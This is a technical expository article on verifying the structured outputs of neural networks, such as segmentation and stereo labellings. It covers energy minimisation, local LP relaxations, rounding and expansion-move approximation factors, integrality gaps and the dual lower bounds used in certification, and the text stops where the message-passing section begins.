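# Verifying structured outputs of neural networks with approximation guarantees

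## What a structured output is and what can be verified about it

Some neural networks produce many linked labels at once instead of a single answer. For example, a network for street scenes gives every pixel of a photograph a label such as pedestrian, car, tree or building, and the full set of labels is its structured output. (In work on language models, the phrase usually means text in a fixed format such as JSON.) To verify a structured output is to prove, by calculation rather than by trying examples, that it has a stated property. The property might be that no other set of labels fits the network's scores better, or that no small change to the photograph can change the labels of more than a few pixels. The tools come from two fields that developed largely separately. Combinatorial optimisation studies how to find the best set of linked labels, and neural network verification studies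 what a trained network can output over a whole range of inputs.

Image segmentation, the street-scene task, is the standard example. *Discrete Graphical Models* (Savchynskyy, 2019) describes it as giving each pixel a label from a finite set, assuming that neighbouring pixels are more likely to share a label than to differ. Stereo depth estimation has the same form. Two cameras photograph a scene from different viewpoints, and each pixel gets a whole number, say from 0 to 255, for the distance of the surface it shows. Neighbouring pixels on a smooth surface have similar numbers. In node classification, the graph comes with the data. For example, a neural network might label each article in a citation network by subject, using the features of that article and of the articles linked to it.

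All three tasks have a graph, a finite set of labels, and a labelling, which assigns one label to every node. Some authors use "structured output" more broadly. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) includes sets, images and language, and requires only some measure of distance between two outputs.

### Independent choice and joint choice

For each node $u$ and label $i$, the network computes the cost $c(u,i)$ of giving $u$ that label. Many networks output scores where higher is better, and flipping the sign turns these into costs. There are two common ways to get labels from the costs.

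The simpler method takes the highest-scoring label at each node and ignores the labels of its neighbours. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) certifies segmentation networks that work this way. Their labels are linked only through the network, since one change to the image can change the scores of many pixels together.

The other design chooses all the labels jointly, by adding a cost for neighbouring labels that fit badly together and minimising the total. Models of this kind, called Markov random fields, dominated stereo matching before deep networks, according to *Neural Markov Random Field for Stereo Matching* (2024). *Conditional Random Fields as Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zheng, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2015) attached one to a segmentation network and obtained top results on the Pascal VOC 2012 benchmark.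 But the same layer made no statistically significant difference on two sets of medical scans in *Conditional Random Fields as Recurrent Neural Networks for 3D Medical Imaging Segmentation* (Monteiro, Figueiredo and Oliveira, 2018). The 2024 stereo network returns to this design but replaces the hand-designed costs with neural modules. Both it and the 2015 network build on mean-field inference, an approximation that returns labels without proving that no better labelling exists.

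### The energy and why it is hard to minimise

The total cost of a labelling $y$ is its energy:

$$E(y) = \sum_{u} c(u, y_u) + \sum_{uv} \theta_{uv}(y_u, y_v)$$

The first sum runs over the nodes of the graph and the second over its edges. The edge term $\theta_{uv}(i,j)$ is the energy added when $u$ has label $i$ and $v$ has label $j$. If each labelling has probability proportional to $\exp(-E(y))$, the labelling with the least energy is also the most probable, so it is usually called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) labelling. Some models add terms for larger groups of nodes, as *Higher Order Conditional Random Fields in Deep Neural Networks* (2015) does, but most of the theory concerns pairs.

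Two families of edge costs matter most. In the Potts model, the edge cost is a weight $w(u,v) \ge 0$ if the two ends have different labels, and zero otherwise. The weight can vary from edge to edge, and Savchynskyy notes that segmentation improves a good deal when it depends on the colours in the image. In metric labelling, the edge cost is $w(u,v)\,d(i,j)$, where $d$ is a distance between labels. This distance is zero from a label to itself and positive otherwise, is symmetric, and satisfies the triangle inequality. The Potts model is the special case where any two different labels are at distance 1. For depth, the natural choice is $d(i,j)=|i-j|$.

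MAP labelling is NP-hard: a method that solved every case in polynomial time would do the same for a large class of problems for which nobody has found such a method. The number of labellings, $L^n$ for $L$ labels and $n$ nodes, doesn't by itself make the search hard, since a road map also has exponentially many routes and a standard algorithm finds the shortest one quickly. Savchynskyy's proof starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a tour of a graph can visit every vertex exactly once. The corresponding labelling problem has one node for each position in the tour and one label for each vertex of the graph. The node terms of the energy are all zero. The edge term for two consecutive positions is zero if the graph links their vertices and infinite if it doesn't. The edge term for any two positions is also infinite if they have the same vertex. The least energy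 is then zero exactly when a tour exists.

Minimising the energy of a Potts model is still NP-hard when the number of labels can vary from three upwards, even on planar graphs, as Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2021) note in *Graph cuts always find a global optimum for Potts models*. Li, Shekhovtsov and Huber (2016) proved in *Complexity of Discrete Energy Minimization Problems* that, if edge costs are unrestricted, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an energy within any constant factor of the minimum unless P = NP, even with two labels. With three or more labels, the same holds on planar graphs, which include pixel grids. Polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a constant factor for Potts energies, which is one reason these energies get so much attention.

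Li and colleagues survey the easy cases. On a tree, dynamic programming finds the exact minimum. It starts at the leaves and records, for each possible label of a parent, the labeling of everything below it that gives the lowest value. At the root, it picks the entry with the lowest value and traces the choices back down to the leaves. The method extends to graphs that are nearly trees, but its running time is exponential in the treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. The treewidth of a pixel grid grows with the grid's side length, so the method is of little use for large images.

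The other main exception restricts the edge costs and leaves the graph free. With two labels, 0 and 1, the problem reduces to a minimum cut in a network, which fast algorithms solve, whenever every edge satisfies

$$\theta_{uv}(0,1)+\theta_{uv}(1,0) \;\ge\; \theta_{uv}(0,0)+\theta_{uv}(1,1).$$

Costs of this kind are submodular. A two-label Potts model is always submodular, because the left side is $2w(u,v)$ and the right side is zero, so separating foreground from background can be solved exactly. Minimum cuts also handle many ordered labels if the edge cost is a convex function of the difference between labels, such as $|i-j|$. Capping the cost limits the penalty for a sharp jump in depth at the edge of an object, but it makes the problem NP-hard again.

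### Three claims

Suppose a system has returned a labelling $\hat y$. A verifier may have to prove any of these claims about it:

- (a) For the given scores, $\hat y$ has the least energy of all labellings, or exceeds the least by no more than a stated amount.
- (b) $\hat y$ stays the labelling of least energy for all scores in a given range.
- (c) For all inputs in a given set, the system returns $\hat y$, or a labelling that differs from it at no more than $r$ nodes.

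Claim (a) is about optimisation alone, regardless of where the scores came from. Claim (b) allows for scores that are only estimates. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2017), in *Optimality of Approximate Inference Algorithms on Stable Instances*, study one version of it: an instance is $(\beta,\gamma)$-stable if its MAP labelling is unique and stays the unique optimum when each edge weight $w$ is changed to any value between $w/\beta$ and $\gamma w$. Their definition keeps the node costs fixed. In a system where a network computes the node costs and the edge weights are fixed, a change of input affects only the node costs, so results of this kind don't transfer directly.

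Claim (c) covers the whole system, including the network. The set of inputs might be all images within a given distance of a photograph. For node classification, it might be all graphs that an attacker can produce by changing a limited number of links, and *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) handles limits on changes at each node as well as across the whole graph. Massena and colleagues distinguish between how bad the output can get when the input changes by a given amount and how much the input must change to do a given amount of damage. Computing exact answers is impractical, so they compute conservative bounds.

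If the range of scores in (b) contains every score the network produces on the set of inputs in (c), and the system always finds the true MAP labelling, then (b) implies (c) with $r=0$. The converse fails because the range usually contains combinations of scores that no input in that set produces.

None of the three claims means that the labels are correct. A network that confidently labels a pedestrian as a tree can satisfy all of them. Li and colleagues point out that image processing is usually judged by the number of correctly labelled pixels, which is only implicitly related to energy. Massena and colleagues do certify pixel accuracy, by counting the pixels that match a human annotation and provably still match it under attack. This requires an annotation, which a system in use won't have.

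### Proving a claim with bounds

In a small example, two neighbouring pixels are each labelled road or kerb, and a Potts edge of weight 2 connects them. The unary energies are 1 for road and 4 for kerb at pixel 1, and 3 for road and 2 for kerb at pixel 2.

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Node costs | Edge cost | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | road | 1 + 3 | 0 | 4 |
| road | kerb | 1 + 2 | 2 | 5 |
| kerb | kerb | 4 + 2 | 0 | 6 |
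| kerb | road | 4 + 3 | 2 | 9 |

Independent choice gives road–kerb. Joint choice gives road–road, because the edge cost outweighs pixel 2's slight preference for kerb.

Such a table would be too large to write out for a million pixels, so a verifier works with bounds. The energy of any labelling is an upper bound on the least energy, and road–road gives 4. A lower bound has to hold for all labellings. A simple one ignores the edge cost, which is never negative, and adds up the lowest label cost at each pixel, giving 1 + 2 = 3. So the least energy lies between 3 and 4. This proves the weaker form of claim (a), that road–road is at most 1 above the least energy, but not that road–road is the best labelling.

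A lower bound that covers only the labellings other than road–road is enough to prove claim (a). Each of these labellings has at least one kerb pixel. If pixel 1 is kerb, the energy is at least 4 + 2 = 6, even without the edge term. If pixel 1 is road, then pixel 2 must be kerb, and the energy is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. All the other labellings therefore have energy at least 5, while road–road has energy 4, so claim (a) holds in full with a margin of 1.

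Claim (b) also follows from the margin. If each node cost changes by at most $\delta$, road–road costs at most $4+2\delta$ and every rival costs at least $5-2\delta$, so road–road remains the best for any $\delta$ below 1/4. Comparing road–road with each rival separately raises this bound to 1/2. Road–kerb and road–road share the cost of pixel 1, so a change in that cost affects both equally, and the gap of 1 between them shrinks by at most $2\delta$. The gap to kerb–kerb is 2 and shrinks by at most $4\delta$, and the gap to kerb–road is 5 and shrinks by at most $2\delta$. At $\delta = 1/2$, road–kerb can tie with road–road.

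Claim (c) holds if a separate proof shows that no allowed change to the image moves any node cost by more than 0.2, because road–road is then the output for every allowed image. If the best provable figure is 0.6, claim (b) fails for that range, but (c) may still be true, because the network may never produce the harmful combination of costs. When each label is chosen independently, the certificate also uses the count $r$. The gap between the two labels is 3 at pixel 1 and 1 at pixel 2. If each cost can move by up to 1, a gap can shrink by up to 2, so pixel 1 is safe, pixel 2 isn't, and the certificate has $r=1$.

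The crude bound of 3 shows that the energy of road–road is at most 1 above the minimum, an additive margin, and at most 4/3 times the minimum, a multiplicative factor. Adding 100 to both costs of pixel 1 raises every energy by 100, which leaves the ranking of the labellings and the margin unchanged but reduces the factor from 4/3 to 104/103. Doubling all the costs doubles the margin and leaves the factor unchanged. The factor makes sense only if energies are positive, which Li and colleagues require in their definition, but network scores can often be positive or negative. *Beyond Perturbation Stability* (Lang, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) shows that models with node costs of either sign are equivalent to models with non-negative ones. This equivalence is enough for finding the best labelling, but a factor proved after shifting the costs to make them non-negative holds only for the shifted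 energy. The additive margin is the relevant measure for claims (b) and (c), because they depend on whether a change in the scores can close a gap.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. Both arguments for claim (b) above are sound. The first is incomplete, since it proves nothing for $\delta$ between 1/4 and 1/2, where the claim is true.

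Practical tools return one of three answers: the property holds, it fails (with an input that violates it as evidence), or unknown. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which a correct "holds" or "fails" earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The scoring reflects the danger of an unsound verifier, which can give wrong answers, compared with an incomplete one, which is only less useful because it sometimes gives no answer.

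Neither property is guaranteed in practice. Eight of the thirteen tools in the main track had at least one result counted as incorrect or as lacking its counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and the fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94. Such results can come from a programming error rather than a flaw in the method. The last-placed tool had 955, and its developer reports a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Many verification methods also reason about exact real numbers, whereas the network runs on rounded ones, so their answers can be wrong for cases very close to a boundary. Completeness also takes time. On 60,000 robustness problems from six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994.

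These figures come mostly from networks with a single answer, such as one class for a whole image. Massena and colleagues observed in 2025 that the segmentation networks in such competitions had all been simple, with fewer than a million parameters. None of the 2026 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a label for every pixel. The closest one uses a scaled-down object detector, and its property holds as long as at least one of the many predicted boxes still detects the same object.

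## Relaxing the labelling problem and rounding it with a guaranteed factor

In the example with road and kerb, the lower bound of 3 came from ignoring the edge cost. A linear program gives a better bound by keeping the edge cost but allowing each node to be split among several labels. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, but the answer may be a mixture of labels at each node, so a second step, called rounding, converts it into a labelling. For several kinds of edge cost, rounding provably raises the cost by at most a fixed factor.

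### The integer program and the local LP

The starting point is an exact description of the problem. For each node $u$ and label $i$, let $x(u,i)$ be 1 if $u$ has label $i$ and 0 otherwise. For each edge $uv$ and each pair of labels, let $x(u,i,v,j)$ be 1 if $u$ has label $i$ and $v$ has label $j$. Chekuri, Khanna and colleagues (2005), in *A Linear Programming Formulation and Approximation Algorithms for the Metric Labeling Problem*, write metric labelling as

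$$\min \sum_u\sum_i c(u,i)\,x(u,i)+\sum_{uv} w(u,v)\sum_{i,j} d(i,j)\,x(u,i,v,j)$$

subject to

$$\sum_i x(u,i)=1,\qquad \sum_j x(u,i,v,j)=x(u,i),\qquad \sum_i x(u,i,v,j)=x(v,j),$$

with every variable equal to 0 or 1.

The first constraint gives each node exactly one label. The other two make each edge's pair variables match the labels of its ends, $u$ and $v$. If $u$ has label 3, the pair variables in which $u$ has label 3 must add up to 1, and the rest must be 0. The same holds at $v$, so the only pair variable equal to 1 is the one for the labels assigned to both ends. Without these constraints, a solution could use a pair of equal labels on every edge, whatever labels the nodes had, and the edge cost would always be zero.

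The local LP drops only the last condition. Variables may now take any value from 0 upwards, and the remaining constraints keep them from exceeding 1. Every labelling still satisfies these constraints, so the LP's minimum is a lower bound on the least energy. If an optimal solution of the LP contains only zeros and ones, it is a labelling whose energy equals this bound, so the labelling is optimal and the relaxation is tight. The relaxation is always tight when the graph is a tree, as Chekuri and colleagues show. Two pixels joined by one edge form a tree, so in the road-and-kerb example the local LP gives 4 instead of 3, which proves that road–road is the best labelling.

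The edge variables have a physical reading. Think of the values $x(u,i)$ as piles of earth, one for each label, with a total weight of 1. The edge variables describe how to move the piles at $u$ into the arrangement at $v$, and moving one unit from label $i$ to label $j$ costs $d(i,j)$. The LP always picks the cheapest plan, and for this reason many papers call it the earthmover relaxation. In the Potts model, earth that stays at its label moves for free and all other earth costs 1 per unit. The edge then costs $w(u,v)\,D(u,v)$, where

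$$D(u,v)=\tfrac12\sum_i |x(u,i)-x(v,i)|$$

is the share of the earth that has to move.

### A triangle where the relaxation is not tight

Take three nodes A, B and C, with a Potts edge of weight 1 between each pair. Node A may have label 1 or 2, node B label 2 or 3, and node C label 1 or 3, all at zero cost. Each node's other labels have infinite cost.

If two edges joined nodes with the same label, all three nodes would share that label, but no label is available to all three. So at least two edges join nodes with different labels, and the energy is at least 2. Giving label 2 to A and B and label 1 to C achieves this minimum.

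The LP can put weight 1/2 on each of a node's two labels. On the edge between A and B, both nodes have weight 1/2 on label 2, and that weight does not move. The other 1/2 moves from label 1 to label 3, which adds 1/2 to the objective. The other two edges each add 1/2 in the same way, for a total of 1.5.

No fractional solution has a lower objective value. Let $a=x(A,1)$, $b=x(B,2)$ and $c=x(C,3)$. The earth that stays in place on the edge AB is the smaller of $1-a$ and $b$, so it is at most their average, $(1-a+b)/2$. The corresponding bounds for BC and CA are $(1-b+c)/2$ and $(1-c+a)/2$. The three bounds sum to 3/2, so at least $3-3/2=1.5$ units must move.

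The LP's value is below 2 because its constraints on agreement apply to each edge separately. They allow the two nodes of each edge to agree half the time. But no random choice among real labellings makes all three pairs agree half the time, since each labelling has at most one agreeing edge.

A verifier that uses the local LP is therefore sound but incomplete. Given the best labelling and the bound of 1.5, it can prove only that the labelling is within 0.5 of the least energy. In this example every energy is a whole number, so the verifier can round the bound up to 2 and prove the labelling optimal, but this rounding seldom works with the scores of a real network.

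Any metric labelling problem can be rewritten so that each label is either forbidden or free at each node. Chekuri and colleagues describe a construction by Julia Chuzhoy that replaces each positive node cost $c(v,j)$ with a new node joined to $v$ by an edge. The new node can take any label except $j$ at no cost. If $v$ has a label other than $j$, the new node copies it and the edge costs nothing. If $v$ has label $j$, the new node must take a different label, and the edge's weight is set so that the minimum cost of doing so is exactly $c(v,j)$.

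### Kleinberg and Tardos's rounding

Kleinberg and Tardos, who introduced metric labelling, gave a rounding method for the Potts model. It starts with every node unlabelled and repeats three steps:

1. Draw one of the $k$ labels at random, each with probability $1/k$. Call it $i$.
2. Draw a threshold $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Give label $i$ to every unlabelled node $u$ with $x(u,i)\ge\theta$.

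The method stops when every node has a label.

In the triangle, every positive value is 1/2, so a threshold above 1/2 has no effect. A lower threshold gives the drawn label to both nodes that can have it. The third node can't have that label and later gets one of its own two. Exactly two edges then join different labels, so the energy is 2 in every run, which is 4/3 of the LP's value.

The method depends on all nodes sharing the same random draws. Kumar (2014), in *Rounding-based Moves for Metric Labeling*, considers the case where each node instead draws its own label independently, using the values $x(u,i)$ as probabilities. Suppose every node is split evenly among all the labels. The LP's edge cost is then zero, because neighbouring nodes have identical distributions, but neighbours that draw independently usually end up with different labels, so no finite factor bounds the rounded edge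 cost in terms of the LP's.

The proof of the factor 2 treats node costs and edge costs separately. In any round, an unlabelled node $u$ gets label $i$ with probability $x(u,i)/k$, because the method must draw $i$ and the threshold must be no higher than $x(u,i)$. These probabilities sum to $1/k$ over all labels. So when $u$ gets a label, it is label $i$ with probability $x(u,i)$, and the expected node cost equals the node cost in the LP.

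For an edge $uv$, consider the first round in which at least one end gets a label. With label $i$ drawn, at least one end gets it if $\theta$ is no higher than the larger of $x(u,i)$ and $x(v,i)$. Exactly one end gets it if $\theta$ lies between the two. The larger values add up to $1+D(u,v)$ over all labels, and the differences add up to $2D(u,v)$. The probability that this round labels only one end is therefore

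$$\frac{2D(u,v)}{1+D(u,v)}\;\le\;2D(u,v).$$

An edge adds nothing to the objective if both ends get the label together, and at most $w(u,v)$ if only one does. Its expected contribution is thus at most $2\,w(u,v)\,D(u,v)$, twice its contribution in the LP. In the triangle, $D=1/2$ on each edge, so the tighter bound $2D/(1+D)$ gives 2/3 per edge and 2 in total, which is exactly what the rounding produces.

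Adding up the nodes and edges gives

$$\text{expected energy}\;\le\;\text{LP node cost}+2\times\text{LP edge cost}.$$

If no node cost is negative, the right side is at most twice the LP's value and so at most twice the least energy.

The inequality with separate node and edge costs is more useful for verification than the plain factor 2, because a constant added to all the costs at one node appears once on each side and cancels. Kumar defines all his factors this way, multiplying only the edge costs, so they hold for node costs of either sign. The inequality also implies that, on average, the cost of the rounded labelling exceeds the LP bound by at most the LP's edge cost, which the solver has already computed.

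The guarantee holds only on average, so a single run can do worse. But the gap between the returned labelling's energy and the LP bound is a valid margin in every run.

### Expansion moves

Solving the local LP directly is slow for images because it has one variable for each edge and each pair of labels. A million-pixel grid has about two million edges, so with 256 depth labels it needs about 130 billion edge variables. *Fast Approximate Energy Minimization via Graph Cuts* (Boykov, Veksler and Zabih, 2001) avoids the LP and improves a labelling step by step.

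The expansion move method starts from any labelling and goes through the labels in turn. For each label $\alpha$, an expansion move lets any set of nodes switch to $\alpha$ while the others keep their labels. The number of possible moves is exponential in the number of nodes, but a single minimum cut finds the best one. The method makes that move if it lowers the energy, and stops when a full pass through the labels brings no improvement. In experiments by Boykov and colleagues, this took a few passes, and most of the improvement came in the first.

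Each node has only two options, to keep its label or to switch, so a minimum cut can find the best move if the edge costs are submodular. Suppose neighbours $u$ and $v$ now have labels $i$ and $j$. The edge costs $d(i,j)$ if both keep their labels, $d(\alpha,j)$ or $d(i,\alpha)$ if one switches, and zero if both switch, in each case times the weight. Submodularity then requires

$$d(i,\alpha)+d(\alpha,j)\;\ge\; d(i,j),$$

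which is the triangle inequality. This is why the method needs a metric.

Boykov and colleagues prove a bound on the final energy. Let $\hat y$ be a labelling that no expansion move improves, and let $y^*$ be a best labelling. For a label $\alpha$, take the region where $y^*$ assigns $\alpha$, and switch its nodes to $\alpha$ in $\hat y$. This is one expansion move, so it can't lower the energy. Costs outside the region don't change, so they cancel. The cost of $\hat y$ inside the region and on its boundary is therefore no more than the new cost there. In the Potts model, the new cost is at most the node costs of $y^*$ inside the region plus the weights of the boundary edges.

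Now add up these inequalities over all labels. Each node lies in one region, and each edge between two regions lies on two boundaries. The node costs of $y^*$ therefore appear once on the right side and its edge costs twice:

$$E(\hat y)\;\le\;E(y^*)+\text{edge cost of }y^*.$$

The energy is at most the optimum plus the optimum's edge cost, so it is at most twice the optimum if node costs are non-negative. For other metrics, the factor is $2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the largest distance between two different labels to the smallest.

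This bound refers to a labelling that nobody knows, so it gives no number for a particular image. A small change to the argument replaces the unknown labelling with the LP. Instead of the region where $y^*$ has label $\alpha$, take the nodes with $x(u,\alpha)\ge\theta$ in an optimal LP solution. Switching them to $\alpha$ is still an expansion move, and the same inequality holds. Average it over all thresholds and add up over all labels. Each node then counts with total weight 1, because its values add up to 1, and each edge lies on a boundary with total weight $2D(u,v)$. The result, for the Potts model, is

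$$E(\hat y)\;\le\;\text{LP value}+\text{LP edge cost}.$$

This bound matches the one for Kleinberg and Tardos's rounding, except that it holds for every run rather than on average. The cost of a labelling from expansion moves therefore exceeds the LP bound by at most the LP's edge cost.

Boykov and colleagues also studied swap moves, in which each node with one of two chosen labels may keep its label or switch to the other. Swaps work without the triangle inequality, but they have no such guarantee. In one three-pixel example, the best labelling has energy 4, but no swap improves a labelling whose energy $K$ can be arbitrarily large.

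### Factors for other edge costs

For labels on a line with cost $|i-j|$, Chekuri and colleagues round the LP once, using a single random threshold $\theta$ for all nodes. Each node adds up its values $x(u,1)+x(u,2)+\dots$ in order and takes the label at which the total reaches $\theta$. The probability that two neighbours end up on opposite sides of a given point on the line equals the amount of earth that has to cross that point. The expected energy therefore equals the LP's value, and since no labelling can have energy below that value, it is the true minimum. The same holds for any convex function of the difference, including the square.

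Capping the cost at $M$ breaks this argument, so the method for the truncated linear cost combines the two kinds of rounding. In each round it draws a window of $M'$ consecutive labels and a threshold. Each unlabelled node then runs through its values inside the window and gets a label if the running total reaches the threshold. Nodes that don't reach it wait for a later round. Chekuri and colleagues prove that the expected edge cost is at most

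$$2+\max\left(\frac{2M}{M'},\frac{M'}{M}\right)$$

times the cost in the LP. Short windows separate neighbours more often, and the proof counts each separation as a full cost of $M$. With long windows, the proof has to count distances inside the window that the cap would have reduced. The best choice is $M'=\sqrt2\,M$, which gives $2+\sqrt2$, or about 3.41. An earlier local-search method by Gupta and Tardos had a factor of 4.

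For a general metric on $k$ labels, the proof first replaces the distances with distances along a tree whose leaves are the labels. This increases the objective value of the LP solution by a factor of $O(\log k)$. Rounding on the tree then increases it by at most another constant factor.

| Edge cost | Factor from rounding the local LP | Factor from expansion moves |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, or another convex function of the difference | 1 | minimum cuts solve it exactly |
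| Potts | 2 | 2 |
| Truncated linear, $\min(M,\lvert i-j\rvert)$ | $2+\sqrt2\approx3.41$ | $2M$ |
| Truncated quadratic, $\min(M,(i-j)^2)$ | $O(\sqrt M)$ | $2M$, using a Potts substitute |
| General metric on $k$ labels | $O(\log k)$ | $2\rho$ |
| Arbitrary | none | none |

For costs that aren't metrics, such as the truncated quadratic, Boykov and colleagues run the expansion moves on a Potts energy and show that the resulting labelling's energy under the original cost is at most $2\rho$ times the minimum.

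The last row follows from a remark by Chekuri and colleagues that graph colouring reduces to labelling with arbitrary distances. Let the labels be three colours, and let an edge add 1 to the energy if its ends have the same colour and 0 otherwise. The least energy is 0 exactly when the graph has a proper colouring with three colours. An algorithm with any finite factor would have to return energy 0 in that case, so it would decide an NP-hard question. Li and colleagues' result, described earlier, rules out constant factors even with two labels.

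### How far the factors can improve

The integrality gap is the worst-case ratio of the true minimum energy to the LP's minimum. No rounding method can guarantee a smaller factor relative to the LP's minimum, because no labelling has energy below the true minimum. For the same reason, a verifier that uses only the LP bound cannot always prove a smaller factor, even for an optimal labelling.

The triangle example generalizes to the Potts model with $k$ labels. In this version, $k$ nodes are joined pairwise with weight 1, and each has a different forbidden label. The nodes can't all take the same label, so the smallest total for a labelling is $k-1$, reached when one node differs from the rest. If the LP instead splits each node evenly among its $k-1$ allowed labels, each edge contributes $1/(k-1)$, and the total is $k/2$. The ratio of the two totals is $2-2/k$, which is 4/3 for three labels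 and approaches 2 as $k$ grows, so no rounding of this LP can guarantee a factor better than 2 for all Potts problems.

*SDP Gaps and UGC Hardness for Multiway Cut, 0-Extension and Metric Labelling* (Manokaran, Naor and colleagues, 2008) also lists the gap as $2-2/k$. Chekuri and colleagues give a lower bound of $2-1/k$, which can't be right for two labels, because two labels at distance 1 form a linear metric, and by their own theorem the gap is then 1.

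An integrality gap doesn't limit algorithms that don't use the LP. Proving limits on those algorithms requires an assumption from complexity theory, and the weakest assumption, P ≠ NP, gives the weakest limit. Under it, there is a constant c > 1 such that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of c for the Potts model. This follows from the hardness of multiway cut, the special case in which a few nodes have fixed labels and all others may take any label without penalty.

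For general metrics, Chuzhoy and Naor proved that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of $(\log k)^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. They assume that some problem in NP can't be solved in quasi-polynomial time (about $n^{\mathrm{poly}(\log n)}$ steps), which is a common assumption but stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this assumption, the best factor achievable in polynomial time lies between roughly $\sqrt{\log k}$ and $\log k$. The local LP can't lower the upper end of this range, since its integrality gap for general metrics grows in proportion to $\log k$, as Manokaran and colleagues report.

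Karloff, Khot and colleagues (2009) studied a more restricted problem, 0-extension, in *On earthmover distance, Metric labeling, and 0-Extension*. As in multiway cut, some nodes have fixed labels and the others have no node costs, but the distances between labels can form any metric. Even then, the gap of the local LP is at least of order $\sqrt{\log k}$. They also proved, under the same assumption as Chuzhoy and Naor, that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of $(\log n)^{1/4-\varepsilon}$ for $n$ nodes. The best factor that Manokaran and colleagues list for 0-extension is $O(\log k/\log\log k)$.

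Manokaran and colleagues show that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, then for any fixed metric it is NP-hard to guarantee a factor below the local LP's integrality gap. A unique game is a labelling problem where the label at one end of an edge determines the only acceptable label at the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where nearly all edges can be satisfied from games where almost none can. If it is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 4/3 for the Potts model with three labels, for example, unless P = NP. The proof doesn't use the triangle inequality, so it also applies to the truncated quadratic cost.

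Semidefinite programs are stronger relaxations than linear programs but slower to solve, and they improve the factor for some other problems. But Manokaran and colleagues showed, without relying on the conjecture, that the natural semidefinite version of the local LP has exactly the same gap. The hardness result applies only when the number of labels is fixed, because the problems it constructs are at least doubly exponential in the size of the original gap example.

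These limits still leave room for progress on particular edge costs. For the truncated linear cost, the gap is at most $2+\sqrt2$ and could be smaller. Multiway cut, a restricted case of the Potts model, has a better factor than the general model. According to *Improving the Integrality Gap for Multiway Cut* (2018), the best known factor for multiway cut was 1.2965, by Sharma and Vondrák, compared with 2 for the general Potts model. But a network gives every pixel its own label scores, so this better factor doesn't carry over to segmentation.

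### Moves that match a rounding method

Expansion moves and Kleinberg and Tardos's rounding have the same factor for the Potts model. For the truncated linear cost with $M=4$, however, expansion moves have a factor of 8 and the LP has a factor of 3.41. Kumar showed that the difference comes from the choice of moves. For each rounding method in a large family, he constructed moves with exactly the same factor, using only minimum cuts. *Rounding-based Moves for Semi-Metric Labeling* (Kumar and Dokania, 2016) gives the full proofs and experiments.

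The simplest case applies the single-threshold rounding for labels on a line to any distance $d$. The matching algorithm replaces $d$ with a submodular distance $d'$ that is never smaller than $d$ and at most $t$ times as large, with $t$ as small as possible. A minimum cut then finds the labelling $\hat y$ with the least energy under $d'$. Let $y^*$ be the best labelling for $d$. The energy of $\hat y$ under $d$ is at most its energy under $d'$, which is at most the energy of $y^*$ under $d'$. Replacing $d$ with $d'$ multiplies the edge cost of $y^*$ by at most $t$, so the energy of $\hat y$ under $d$ is at most the node cost of $y^*$ plus $t$ times its edge cost under $d$. Kumar and Dokania prove that the rounding has the same factor $t$, and that a better analysis cannot improve either factor.

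For the truncated linear cost with $k$ labels and cap $M$, this factor is $(k-1)/M$, which is poor. With 256 depth labels and a cap of 4, it is almost 64. Rounding with windows gives a better factor. In the matching moves, each node either keeps its label or takes one from a window of consecutive labels. With a window of one label, these are expansion moves. With a window of $\sqrt2\,M$ labels, they have the factor $2+\sqrt2$. A third type of move uses a hierarchy of label clusters and has a factor of $O(\log k)$ for general metrics.

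The result covers what Kumar calls parallel rounding, which includes all the rounding methods described so far. Archer and colleagues proposed a serial method for metric labelling. Kumar and Dokania say it is an open question whether moves can match it.

Kumar and Dokania compared the methods on standard stereo image pairs. They included TRW, a message-passing method that works on the dual of the local LP. These are the final energies for a truncated linear cost with a cap of 4:

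| Image pair | Expansion | Window moves | Hierarchical moves | TRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsukuba | 657,005 | 656,945 | 654,557 | 654,128 |
| Venus | 2,953,157 | 2,959,133 | 2,946,177 | 2,943,481 |
| Teddy | 1,603,057 | 1,606,558 | 1,596,279 | 1,605,057 |

A better factor didn't reliably give a better labelling. The window moves have a guarantee of 3.41 instead of 8, but they ended with a higher energy than expansion moves on two of the three pairs, and took more than 20 times as long on all three. Kumar and Dokania describe TRW as the most accurate method. That holds for Tsukuba and Venus, but on Teddy both expansion and hierarchical moves reached lower energies.

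The energies in each row differ by less than 1%, far less than the factors allow. With a truncated quadratic cost, expansion moves ended with energies 3% to 9% above those of TRW. Worst-case factors have to cover problems like the triangle, and these images are evidently much easier. But similar energies don't prove that any of them is close to the minimum, since all the methods could have missed a much better labelling. Ruling that out requires a lower bound for the particular image, which any feasible solution of the LP's dual provides.

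## Computing a valid lower bound by message passing

Computing the energy of a labelling takes one pass over the graph, so most of the work in proving claim (a) goes into computing the lower bound. Solving the local LP gives a lower bound, but only once the solver finishes, because the value of an unfinished fractional solution lies above the LP's minimum and can also lie above the least energy. Solvers for the LP's dual give a valid lower bound at every point they visit. They shift costs between neighbouring parts of the graph, and the shifted amounts are their "messages".

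### Moving costs without changing any energy

For an edge $uv$ and a label $i$ at $u$, we can add any number to the node cost $c(u,i)$ and subtract it from every entry of the edge cost $\theta_{uv}$ in which $u$ has label $i$. If a labelling gives $u$ label $i$, the two changes cancel in its energy. Any other labelling uses none of the changed entries. Every labelling therefore keeps its energy, and the new costs are a reparametrisation of the old ones.

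Let $\phi_{v\to u}(i)$ be the amount moved from the edge $uv$ to label $i$ at $u$. The new costs are

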